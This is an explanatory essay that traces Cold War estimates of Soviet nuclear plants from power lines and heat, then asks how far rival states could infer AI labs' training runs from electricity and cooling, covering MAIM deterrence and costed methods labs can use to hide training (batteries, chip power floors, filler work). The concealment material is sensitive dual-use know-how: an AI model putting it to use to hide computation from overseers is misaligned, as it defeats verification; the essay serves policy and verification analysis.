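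The edge of the picture cut off the power lines running south from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of the first line from there "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, not Sverdlovsk. Photographs from a camera balloon later showed that the route also bypassed the industrial town of Nizhniy Tagil, so he concluded that the power station was there only to supply the two atomic sites.

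By April 1959, Reeves had worked out that ten high-voltage lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk and had estimated the power use of all three sites. In July, a U-2 spy plane photographed the area.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | What the U-2 photographs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW ± 15% | the estimate was about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW ± 30% | nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | up to 100 MW | the substations were as he had described |

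If Reeves's estimate was 10% too high, Verkh Neyvinsk drew about 910 megawatts, well within his range of 850 to 1,150. This is impressive, but the check also relied on photographs of electrical equipment rather than a meter, so it may have rested on some of the same assumptions. Lowenhaupt wasn't a neutral judge either, since he had spent days urging Reeves to attempt the puzzle.

The Kyshtym estimate was weaker. Its range, 105 to 195 megawatts, was twice as wide in percentage terms, and nobody could check it because of the cloud. It was also less useful, because a plutonium reactor uses electricity mainly to pump its cooling water. The amount of plutonium it makes depends on the heat from its fuel, which Reeves's method didn't measure.

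### What Soviet censorship protected

The censors hid the labels in the photograph, but they couldn't remove every related fact from the technical press. Engineers wrote about details like the length of a new power line or the ninth generator at a station, which were harmless until somebody combined them.

Censorship was better at hiding what a site was for. Before Reeves's work, analysts had thought the enrichment plant was probably at Nizhnyaya Tura, because it had a large new power station. German scientists who returned from the Soviet Union in 1955 revealed that the plant was at Verkh Neyvinsk. Most of the electricity was evidently going there, 100 miles down the line. The first guess was partly right, though. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* lists Nizhnyaya Tura as a producer of enriched uranium until the late 1950s, after which it assembled warheads.

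In 1961, the National Photographic Interpretation Center searched part of the Urals for new industry that might explain the region's large power supply, and found none in the areas free of cloud. It did find two probable 110-kilovolt lines that disappeared under cloud near the town of Arti, where maps showed nothing that would need them. The lines could have led to a secret plant, but there was some evidence of a chemical works nearby.

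Analysts often needed other sources to know where to look. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes how the CIA chose a target near Tomsk, in Siberia, for a U-2 flight in August 1957. A German prisoner of war who had worked there as a tailor remembered where 12,000 prisoners had gone to build a secret plant. A fur hat from another former resident carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. The photographs confirmed the site and showed a gaseous-diffusion plant about one-sixth the size of the one at Oak Ridge, which by then drew about 2,000 megawatts.

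To estimate the Tomsk plant's total output, analysts needed to know how long it had been running, which the photographs couldn't show. A defector who had helped build the site supplied many of the missing dates.

By 1965, US intelligence had found all the Soviet plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium, according to Bukharin. Analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into the gaseous-diffusion plants, but they were very uncertain about how efficiently the plants used it. They could therefore only roughly estimate how much enriched uranium the plants produced.

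### Judging reactors by their cooling water

Soviet planners knew that heat could reveal a reactor. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the atomic project's scientific director, asked to move the first plutonium complex to a lake near Kyshtym. At the site first proposed, the reactor would have needed cooling towers, where water at about 80 °C would have given off large clouds of steam, especially in winter. A large lake could absorb the heat without towers. Enemy pilots might navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov argued that the area had many others of a similar shape.

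Later reactors at Tomsk did have cooling towers, and the CIA used them to detect an exaggerated Soviet claim. At a Geneva conference in September 1958, the Soviet delegation showed a film about a new nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia". According to Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia*, the delegation claimed that each reactor produced 100 megawatts of electricity at an efficiency of 22%.

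At that efficiency, the reactor would produce 455 megawatts of heat and release 355 of those megawatts through its cooling system. The CIA knew from Soviet technical literature that similar towers each removed 200 to 220 megawatts, so two towers would have been enough. Witnesses disagreed about how many towers the film showed, so Lowenhaupt went to the last screening and counted four. If one was a spare, the other three could remove about 600 megawatts, which implied that the reactor produced 700 megawatts of heat and that the plant's efficiency was 14%. Reeves later arrived at the same estimate by matching the turbines in the film to a low-pressure model in a Soviet journal.

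The low efficiency suggested that the reactor's main product was plutonium. The reactor's total power was still in doubt, because a U-2 photograph from 1957 showed a discharge channel leading away from the pump house. The power was 700 megawatts if the operators reused the cooling water. If they discharged it hot, the power could be 1,700 megawatts and plutonium production about 2.4 times as high, with the same electricity output and the same heat leaving the towers.

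*Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) gives a later figure between the two, an average power of about 1,200 megawatts for the Tomsk reactor EI-2. That reactor started up in September 1958 and was almost certainly the one in the film. An estimate based on the towers alone would therefore have been far too low, because much of the heat was leaving by another route.

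### Watching heat from orbit

By 2000, civilian satellites could do some of this work. Hui Zhang and Frank von Hippel wanted to know whether they could help to verify a proposed treaty that would end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, concluded that they could detect operating production reactors and large gaseous-diffusion plants. In his companion article, Zhang works out what each kind of plant would require:

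| Plant | Sign that it is running | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor with cooling towers | vapor leaving towers at least 10 meters across | ordinary images with 1-meter pixels |
| Reactor with a cooling pond | warm water over 2 to 8 square kilometers per 1,000 MW of heat | thermal images with 120-meter pixels |
| Large gaseous-diffusion plant (Portsmouth, Ohio; 2,260 MW) | hot roofs and vapor plumes | thermal images with 120-meter pixels |
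| Medium gaseous-diffusion plant (Lanzhou, China; 86 MW) | a hot roof about 60 meters wide | thermal images with 60- to 90-meter pixels |

Thermal satellite images are most useful for confirming that a plant is shut down. A diffusion plant can't run without cooling towers or a body of water to take its heat. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, thermal images from the Landsat-5 satellite showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the cooling pond, which meant that all four reactors were off.

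Occasional images are enough because the plants work slowly. Uranium fuel must spend at least several weeks in a reactor to produce a useful concentration of plutonium, and a diffusion plant making weapons-grade uranium takes two to three months to reach steady operation.

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested this kind of monitoring on the Portsmouth enrichment plant with two Landsat-5 images. The roofs of the plant's three main buildings were 11 to 12 °C warmer than the average of the surrounding scene in February 1991, and 18 to 22 °C warmer in March 1994. The day of the 1991 image was windy, and Bernstein calculated that a wind of 24 kilometers an hour could cool the roofs by about 15 °C.

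A simple heat balance explains why the roofs were warm:

k × (T_inside − T_roof) ÷ d = heat the roof loses to the air by convection and radiation

Here k is how well the roof conducts heat, which Bernstein took as 0.5 watts per meter per degree, and d is its thickness, 0.1 meters. With 60 °C under the ceiling and 4 °C outside, the roof settles at 18 °C and about 210 watts pass through each square meter. But Portsmouth used about 6,000 watts of electricity per square meter of its main buildings, so only 3 or 4% of the heat left through the solid roof. The rest went mainly into the cooling towers and out through vents.

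Roof temperature is therefore a poor measure of how hard a plant is working. By 1994, operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the equipment in one Portsmouth building. Its roof was only 4 °C cooler than the hottest building's, and image-processing errors could account for half the difference. Bernstein also had no image of the plant fully shut down, and the sun would have kept even an empty building warmer than the ground around it. He concluded that thermal images could help trigger or prepare for an inspection, but couldn't replace one.

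### A recent test at Yongbyon

Analysts still use these methods at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. Its small plutonium reactor, designed to generate 5 megawatts of electricity, releases warm water into a river. *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*, from the Washington research center CSIS, reports that Landsat thermal images from January and February 2022 showed this discharge and a semicircle of open water in the frozen river. CSIS took this as confirmation that the reactor was running.

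The building's surface temperature has since become a misleading sign of whether the reactor is running. Workers replaced the walls and roof between April and August 2025. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that on January 22, 2026, the surface was at −14 to −15 °C, about as cold as the forest across the river. In another image, the building was at 3 to 4 °C while the water entering the river was at 8 °C. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* suggests that the new material may be meant to hide heat from satellites. That is a guess about North Korea's intentions, and ordinary insulation would also make the surface colder.

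Hot water from the cooling system showed that the reactor was running, although an analyst who looked only at the building might have concluded that it was off. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) describes December 2025 images of the snow-covered site, which show the hot water being discharged and steam rising from the turbine building. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) reports that the discharge continued from January to April 2026.

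### How centrifuges weakened the method

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outward. Bernstein estimates that a centrifuge plant uses about a tenth of the electricity of a gaseous-diffusion plant with the same capacity, and has about a tenth of the roof area. A centrifuge plant also doesn't need cooling towers. Zhang calculated that a thermal satellite would need 20-meter pixels and the ability to distinguish 0.1 °C to detect the plant's warm roof. SatVu's HotSat-2 has 3.5-meter pixels, which are more than sharp enough, but it may not be able to detect such a small temperature difference when sun and wind also affect the roof's temperature.

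The most serious known failure of the power method was at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of Reeves's success. Bukharin reports that a pilot centrifuge plant began running there in 1957, two years before Reeves finished his estimate. The first part of a much larger plant opened in 1962, and all of it was working by 1964. That year, US intelligence judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union had such a large gaseous-diffusion complex.

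A more accurate power estimate might not have helped. Reeves's margin of error was 150 megawatts either way. At Bernstein's ratio, centrifuges drawing 150 megawatts could do as much enrichment as a diffusion plant drawing 1,500, so a centrifuge plant could have produced more than the whole diffusion plant while drawing no more power than the margin of error. Early Soviet centrifuges may have been less efficient than this, but a correct power figure can quickly become misleading when the technology changes.

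Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet program, patented a centrifuge design in the West after he went home. Soviet managers regarded the design as their own but did not complain, because that would have revealed that they were using it.

Heat is still ambiguous evidence at centrifuge plants. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reported that melted snow in March 2025 suggested activity at Yongbyon's enrichment plant. But CSIS had concluded from the 2022 images that the plant was occupied but not necessarily operating, since people heat a building even when its machines are off. CSIS's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* later compared two years of Landsat images with known periods of operation and found that the plant's heat matched them only some of the time.

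Construction can be easier to recognize. In June 2025, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that a new building at Yongbyon was similar in dimensions and features to another North Korean enrichment plant. According to CSIS, construction began in mid-December 2024 and the exterior was largely complete by early June.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The comparison works best for the physical size of a site. Like a diffusion plant, a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts needs power lines or generators and must release its heat somewhere. Reeves's result suggests that a careful analyst can estimate such a load to within about 10% from indirect evidence, at least in a favorable case. Tomsk and Yongbyon also show why analysts should account for every way heat can leave a site before treating a cool roof or a small number of cooling towers as evidence of low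 activity.

Occasional images suit a slow diffusion plant better than a data center, which can change jobs between one image and the next.

Power and heat are poor evidence of what an enrichment plant or a data center is being used for. The Portsmouth plant stopped making weapons-grade uranium in November 1992 and switched to reactor fuel. Its roofs were still hot in 1994, and Bernstein found that thermal images couldn't reveal changes in how the machines inside a building were connected. A data center can likewise draw the same power for permitted and forbidden work.

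The comparison with AI is weakest when an analyst converts power into output. In gaseous diffusion, output was roughly proportional to electricity use. Zhang gives a range of 2.3 to 3 megawatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, so an analyst who knew only that a plant used diffusion would have been uncertain by about 30%. Enrichment made one large jump in efficiency, when centrifuges replaced diffusion, but AI developers buy chips that do more computation per joule every year or two, so an analyst has to keep finding out which chips a data center uses.

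## What a rival state gains from knowing when and how much a lab trains

Electricity limits how much an AI lab can compute, as it once limited Soviet uranium enrichment. A government that measured a rival lab's electrical load could therefore estimate how much the lab computes. It could judge how good the resulting model is much less reliably, because the amount of computation is a weaker predictor of quality.

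| What the rival wants to do | What it needs to know | Likely source | How far that gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the next model | time, scale and type | readings from the site's feeder, or a fast meter | roughly when, but not how good |
| Estimate the total computing stock | scale, at every site | cooling equipment, permits, chip sales | a fair estimate |
| Time espionage or disruption | time, at a particular site | feeder or building records | the start and end of a run |
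| Choose between speeding up and negotiating | scale and type, over months | all of these, plus people inside the lab | little without the people |
| Check public claims | scale | overhead images | often enough to expose an exaggeration |

Detecting the start of a large training run could give a rival several months' warning of a model's release. The largest pre-training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026). Reinforcement learning and safety tests then add more time before release.

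The end of a training run is the most useful date for a spy who wants to steal the model, because that is when the finished version first exists. Timing matters less to someone who only wants to cut the power. If the lab saves a checkpoint every half hour, it loses about a day of work to a one-day outage, whether the outage comes in the first week or the last.

### The case that the leak matters

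The best-known argument for watching a rival's AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. If every state expects this, the threat might deter them all from trying to build it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

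Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act against a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The state must therefore find out about the project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that MAIM is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centers.

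Power and heat could show a rival state part of a lab's training activity. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), works partly because frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to MAIM on the grounds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A rival that knew which few sites were working on the same training run would have a much shorter list of targets, which gives a lab a reason to hide its power load.

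Physical traces of training matter less for now because security at the labs is lax. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay critical of MAIM, agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that most Western labs protect their secrets poorly. A spy who can read a lab's internal messages doesn't need to infer its training schedule from a substation. If the labs tighten their network security, physical traces will become more useful by comparison. They may already be more useful to the United States than to China, since AI Frontiers expects Chinese labs to be much harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese firms release many of their models openly, so anyone can test those directly.

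Labs treat information about their progress as sensitive. When OpenAI released a record of how its models had improved, its chief scientist wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the release gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

Public evidence that states track AI training in this way is lacking. An AI Frontiers essay calls it safe to assume that China monitors American labs, and Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI projects. Neither essay cites a case of a state inferring from a lab's electricity use or heat when the lab was training. An agency that did this would keep it secret, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way. For now, the argument that states do this rests on motive, opportunity and the Cold War precedent.

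### The case that it adds little

Much of the information a rival would want about scale is public. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lower price, a picture of Meta's 11-square-kilometer Hyperion site would cost $165. By November 2025, Epoch AI had mapped 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its coverage has roughly tripled since. It also publishes forecasts, and in 2025 it predicted that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully running by September 2027.

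Those first 13 sites were all in the United States, so the maps helped governments watching American labs more than they helped the American government. The maps don't show when training happens, which is the main thing a load record would add.

AI Frontiers argues that even a complete record of chips, computing power and data centers would be an unreliable sign of AI progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

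That example shows that a rival watching large sites can miss an important model, but it's only one case and nearly two years old. More recent data from the American labs is a better test of how well scale predicts capability.

### How well scale predicts capability now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published records of pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower number is better.

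*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examines the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Equivalently, a model's typical chance of giving the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

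A rival that expected steady growth in computing to bring steady progress would have been badly wrong about 2026. But the chart doesn't show that capability has become less dependent on scale, because it plots loss against the date and so doesn't separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

In the forum post, gw suggests that both contributed. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used spare computing capacity for several larger runs. A rival with the load data might have noticed the larger runs, but the data wouldn't have revealed the accumulated research. The break may also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes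 that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, though he doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

The published loss figures could make power readings more valuable. OpenAI's chart gives the results and dates but omits the amount of computation, which a government could estimate if it had metered the right sites. If the loss fell sharply while training energy barely rose, the government could infer from the two sources together that the lab had found better methods or installed more efficient chips. The estimate of computation would be rough unless the government also knew which chips and number format the lab used.

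Comparisons between individual models are better evidence that the link between scale and capability has weakened:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.
- GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. An analyst who ranked the two by training energy would probably have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.
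- GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pre-training loss. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pre-training, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

Reinforcement learning produced much of recent AI progress, but its longest stage looks like inference on a power meter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning. Developers also began using more computation to produce each answer, which is inference too. Epoch AI can't fully separate the effects of these changes, and a rival with only a record of a data center's power use would find it even harder.

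The link could strengthen again. Mowshowitz sees large gains in pre-training from GPT-5.3 onward, and Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably not use less training computation than its predecessor, as GPT-5 had.

Inferring training from power use is weakest for a developer that is catching up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If a model took 100 megawatts for 90 days, another developer with the same chips could match it a year later in 90 days with 1.7 to 6.3 megawatts, below the size at which Clymer's satellite program found data centers. The estimate depends partly on subjective weights. It also applies only to matching older models, so a government that wants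 to know who will reach a new level first still has good reason to watch the largest sites.

### Taking ordinary work for a breakthrough

A weak signal is dangerous because a government might act on it. In a scenario from AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. American officials then start sabotage plans, and China retaliates. A jump in a data center's load could similarly mislead officials if a popular new product or a large batch of inference caused it.

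False alarms can outnumber real ones even when analysts rarely make mistakes. Suppose a government sees 200 large load increases in a year, and two of them are runs it would consider dangerous. Its analysts recognize both and wrongly flag only 5% of the other 198. They would raise about 12 alarms, 10 of them false. Real analysts would probably do worse, because they can't tell from a power trace whether a run will produce a breakthrough.

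Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want MAIM to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This would probably be hard to detect from a power meter, because it would look like the mixture of inference and small experiments that large labs already run all the time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. A nuclear attack, by contrast, is a clear red line, and a country can see the missiles coming, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

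Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. They cite American warnings of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, which don't specify how destructive it would have to be. This reasonably answers the complaint that MAIM's red lines are unclear, but it doesn't deal with monitoring. A country knows that something has happened after a cyberattack on its power grid, but it might not notice that a rival had handed its research over to AI.

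### Taking a quiet site for restraint

A low reading can be just as misleading, because the lab may have moved the run to another campus or switched to its own generators. It may also be making most of its progress through reinforcement learning at a site that appears to be serving customers.

Agreements that limit only pre-training would make this mistake more likely. Pachocki has proposed that labs stop at agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that such a limit would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning. A rival might then see fewer pre-training runs and conclude that the lab had slowed down, even as its models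 kept improving.

How much a missed run matters depends on how quickly AI could advance once it automates its own research. Critics of MAIM argue that it could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years. A continuous load record or even regular satellite images could show a lab filling new buildings with working machines over months, but only continuous readings would be fast enough if the advance took days.

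### Whether visibility steadies rivals

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a government to attack too early or by mistake. They say any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and that it is a reason for rivals to see more of each other's projects. A government that can see that its rival isn't about to win has less reason to panic. They hope this monitoring would begin with spying and grow into agreed verification.

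AI Frontiers objects that the spying could raise tensions. The access needed to watch a rival's progress can also be used to steal its methods, and the rival can't easily tell which the spies intend. This objection is weaker for monitoring power and heat than for most espionage, because satellite images and load curves don't contain model weights or code. Breaking into a building-management system could still raise tensions, because the operator would have to assume that the intruder might also shut off the cooling.

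Power readings can ease the fear that a rival is secretly doing an enormous training run. If all the known sites are drawing their usual power and a search finds no others, a run several times larger than any before is unlikely. But the readings can't rule out that the rival has found a better algorithm. More visibility might therefore reassure governments that worry mainly about the size of training runs, but it would do little to reassure those that worry about a sudden research breakthrough.

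In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different way to deter conflict, which is to make the American AI industry more resilient. They draw the idea from the Cold War. A country that could withstand both an attack on its data centers and a rival's temporary lead would be under less pressure to act on an ambiguous load reading. Its rivals would also gain less from knowing exactly when its labs were training.

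## What a lab can hide, and what hiding costs

A lab can hide some of these traces cheaply and can't hide others at all. From hardest to easiest to hide, they are the existence of the site, its maximum power, whether it is running, when training runs start and stop, and the rhythm of the training steps. A lab couldn't hide a campus of several square kilometers on any plausible budget. Flattening the rhythm of the training steps adds about 1% to the price of the servers, and the local grid company may require it anyway.

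### The site, its size and whether it is on

A developer can conceal its name for a while by buying land through a shell company, but the roofs, substation and generators remain visible. The lab could instead spread a training run over many small sites. It would have to pay for land, power and cooling at each site, and for fast links between them.

Maximum power is almost as hard to hide. A lab can make a site look larger than it is by installing cooling it doesn't need, but it can't make the site look much smaller, because servers without enough cooling overheat. If the site uses the grid, the utility also has to know the maximum to size the substation. In its May 2026 alert, NERC advises grid planners to collect each site's minimum and maximum load by season, its planned growth, and the split between computing and other equipment. It also recommends a full-load test, where possible, with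 the computers installed and running.

The same alert recommends a new review when an operator converts a site to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, or changes the site's power equipment. An operator that installs batteries to flatten its load may therefore have to tell the grid company.

A lab can make an idle site look busy by running filler work, meaning calculations whose only purpose is to use power. If the site draws 100 megawatts when busy and 25 when idle, the filler work has to add 75 megawatts. That takes 1,800 megawatt-hours a day, which costs $180,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The lab can't make a busy site look idle to someone who can see all of its cooling, because the cooling has to remove the heat the chips produce.

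### When runs start and stop

Load data recorded at long intervals shows the start of a run only if the power level changes. Acun, Hankendi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Power Consumption Flexibility of AI Data Centers for Demand Response Participation*, simulated data centers with 1,000 servers. Average power depended mainly on how many servers were busy, and hardly at all on whether they were training models or running inference. The inference jobs ran in batches and the underlying measurements came from P100 chips, an old Nvidia model, so training and inference may differ more in power use when the inference is for a live chatbot on current hardware. Still, a lab that moves its chips straight from a finished run to experiments or customer requests removes most of the change that a billing meter would record. The lab gives up almost nothing by doing this, because it wants its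 chips busy anyway.

Grid operators will pay for an irregular load. In a demand-response program, customers raise or lower their consumption on request, sometimes by following a signal that changes every two seconds. The simulated sites could vary their load this way by 18 to 55% of its average, which cut their energy costs by 17 to 54%. That could make a training run harder for some observers to recognize, though the grid operator sends the signal and could subtract its effect. Varying the load would also delay training, which is a problem for a lab racing to release a model. Acun and colleagues treated a training job as acceptable even if it took four or five times its minimum duration, including time spent waiting to start.

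Utilities may also know a site's planned load in advance. They compare it with actual load every 5 to 15 minutes and can penalize customers for large deviations, according to Choukse and colleagues.

A new rule in Texas could make sudden drops in a site's power use easier to interpret. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records that state regulators approved requirements for large computing sites to stay connected during voltage and frequency disturbances, effective August 1. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that sites that trip offline could be ordered to disconnect, and that technology companies say compliance could cost them billions of dollars. Once sites stop switching to backup power at every brief fault, a sudden drop on the meter will be better evidence that a training run has stopped.

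### How power smoothing works

Operators smooth their load to protect the grid, whether or not they are concerned about being observed. Generators and long power lines have natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of those frequencies can cause large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty power plant in Florida, swinging by about 200 megawatts, kept the grid oscillating until the plant was taken offline. The synchronized part of a large training load could exceed 200 megawatts.

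A lab can flatten its load by storing energy while the chips wait for data and releasing it while they compute. Capacitors handle the shortest swings. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a power supply in which capacitors fill about half the volume and store 65 joules per GPU, which can cover a 1,000-watt change in a GPU's draw for 65 milliseconds. In a test on one rack training a language model, the supply reduced peak demand by 30%. Santiago Grijalva, an engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that the technology was "a moderate big deal" but limited to Nvidia's high-end systems.

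Batteries can cover longer swings. The rack battery that Jensen and colleagues built follows a simple rule:

Change in grid draw per second = β × (rack draw − grid draw)

With β set to 0.1, the grid draw closes 63% of the gap to a new power level in 10 seconds and 95% in 30. The formula for how coolant blurs fast swings also applies here, with a time constant of 10 seconds. A power swing that repeats every second keeps 1.6% of its height in the grid draw, and one that repeats every 20 seconds keeps 30%. Smoothing at this setting would hide the usual rhythm of training but leave part of the slow rhythm that Meta reported for 100,000 GPUs. The prototype supplied only 10 kilowatts, though the same design could go into every rack.

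The battery system cost $3,500 in parts, or 35 cents a watt. At that price, batteries for 100 megawatts of racks would cost $35 million, compared with about $2.8 billion for the racks. Wear shouldn't add much to the cost, since a battery-aging model predicted a life of about 60 years on one measured training trace and about a decade on a trace with deeper, more frequent swings.

Chip settings can smooth power draw without a battery. On Nvidia's GB200, the operator can limit how fast each GPU's power rises and falls and set a floor on its power during a run. When work stops, the chip keeps burning power for a set time in case the job resumes, then tapers off. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of rated power on their production trace and found that the floor would raise energy use by 10.5%. If the site would otherwise average 100 megawatts, that adds 23 gigawatt-hours over 90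 days, or about $2.3 million.

Even with the highest power floor the GB200 allows, each GPU's power can vary by at least 20% of its rating. If a utility limited a 100-megawatt job to swings of 10 megawatts, chip settings alone couldn't keep it within that limit.

It is unclear how long the chips can keep smoothing their power draw. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the service life of the built-in smoothing on some newer Nvidia racks at one to two years. Choukse and colleagues, who include Nvidia engineers, call the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. Oracle was presenting its own software alternative and Nvidia sells the chips, so both have an interest in the answer. Neither company published wear data.

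Oracle's alternative is filler work controlled by software. A tiny test program runs repeatedly on the GPU, and the software times each run. A quick run means the GPU is idle, so the software starts some matrix multiplications. It stops them within about 5 milliseconds when a slow run indicates that training needs the GPU.

Choukse and colleagues built a similar program and kept the slowdown below 5%. A 5% slowdown would add 4.5 days to a 90-day run. If the $2.8 billion of racks last five years, those days would use up about $7 million of their value, three times the cost of the extra electricity for the chip-level power floor.

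| Method | What it flattens | Energy lost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in the power supply | swings of up to about 60 milliseconds | little | comes with certain Nvidia racks |
| Rack batteries | swings lasting seconds, and part of slower ones | little | about $35 million per 100 MW |
| Chip power floors and ramp limits | training steps, starts and stops | 10.5% in one simulation | electricity and wear on the chips |
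| Filler work | training steps and pauses of any length | up to the whole gap | electricity and up to 5% slower training |
| Battery at the substation | slow changes in the whole site's load | little | a large battery, bought up front |

Jensen and colleagues report that their battery used 19% less energy than filler work in a direct comparison. The saving on a long training run could be quite different, because they tested a retired two-GPU server and much of the gap came from the filler program's warm-up of about 41 seconds. Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage for the fast swings and chip settings for the start and end of a run, since a battery large enough to handle those rare starts and ends would mostly sit unused.

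### How much storage it takes

In the earlier example, a training run drew 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds of each step and 70 megawatts for the other 0.3, or 91 megawatts on average. To hold the grid draw there, a battery must supply 9 megawatts during the high phase and absorb 21 during the low one. The energy that goes in and out is

Storage = swing × D × (1 − D) × length of a step

where D is the share of the step spent at high power. This gives 30 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1, or 6.3 megajoules, which is 1.75 kilowatt-hours, about 3% of an electric car's battery. An engineer who wanted to cover the full swing in either direction would install 30 megawatts of power electronics.

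The power rating therefore determines the size of the battery. Jensen and colleagues used batteries that can deliver at most 2.4 times their capacity per hour, so supplying 30 megawatts would require 12.5 megawatt-hours of capacity, thousands of times the energy each step uses.

Longer interruptions take far more energy storage to hide. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes checkpoint dips that last tens of seconds, much longer than the millisecond dips in some systems. The table is based on an assumed 75-megawatt drop in power during checkpoints, stalls and pauses.

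| What the battery has to cover | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| One-second training steps with a 30 MW swing | 1.75 kWh |
| 20-second training steps with a 30 MW swing | 35 kWh |
| A 30-second checkpoint | 625 kWh |
| A three-minute stall | 3,750 kWh |
| A day-long pause | 1,800,000 kWh |

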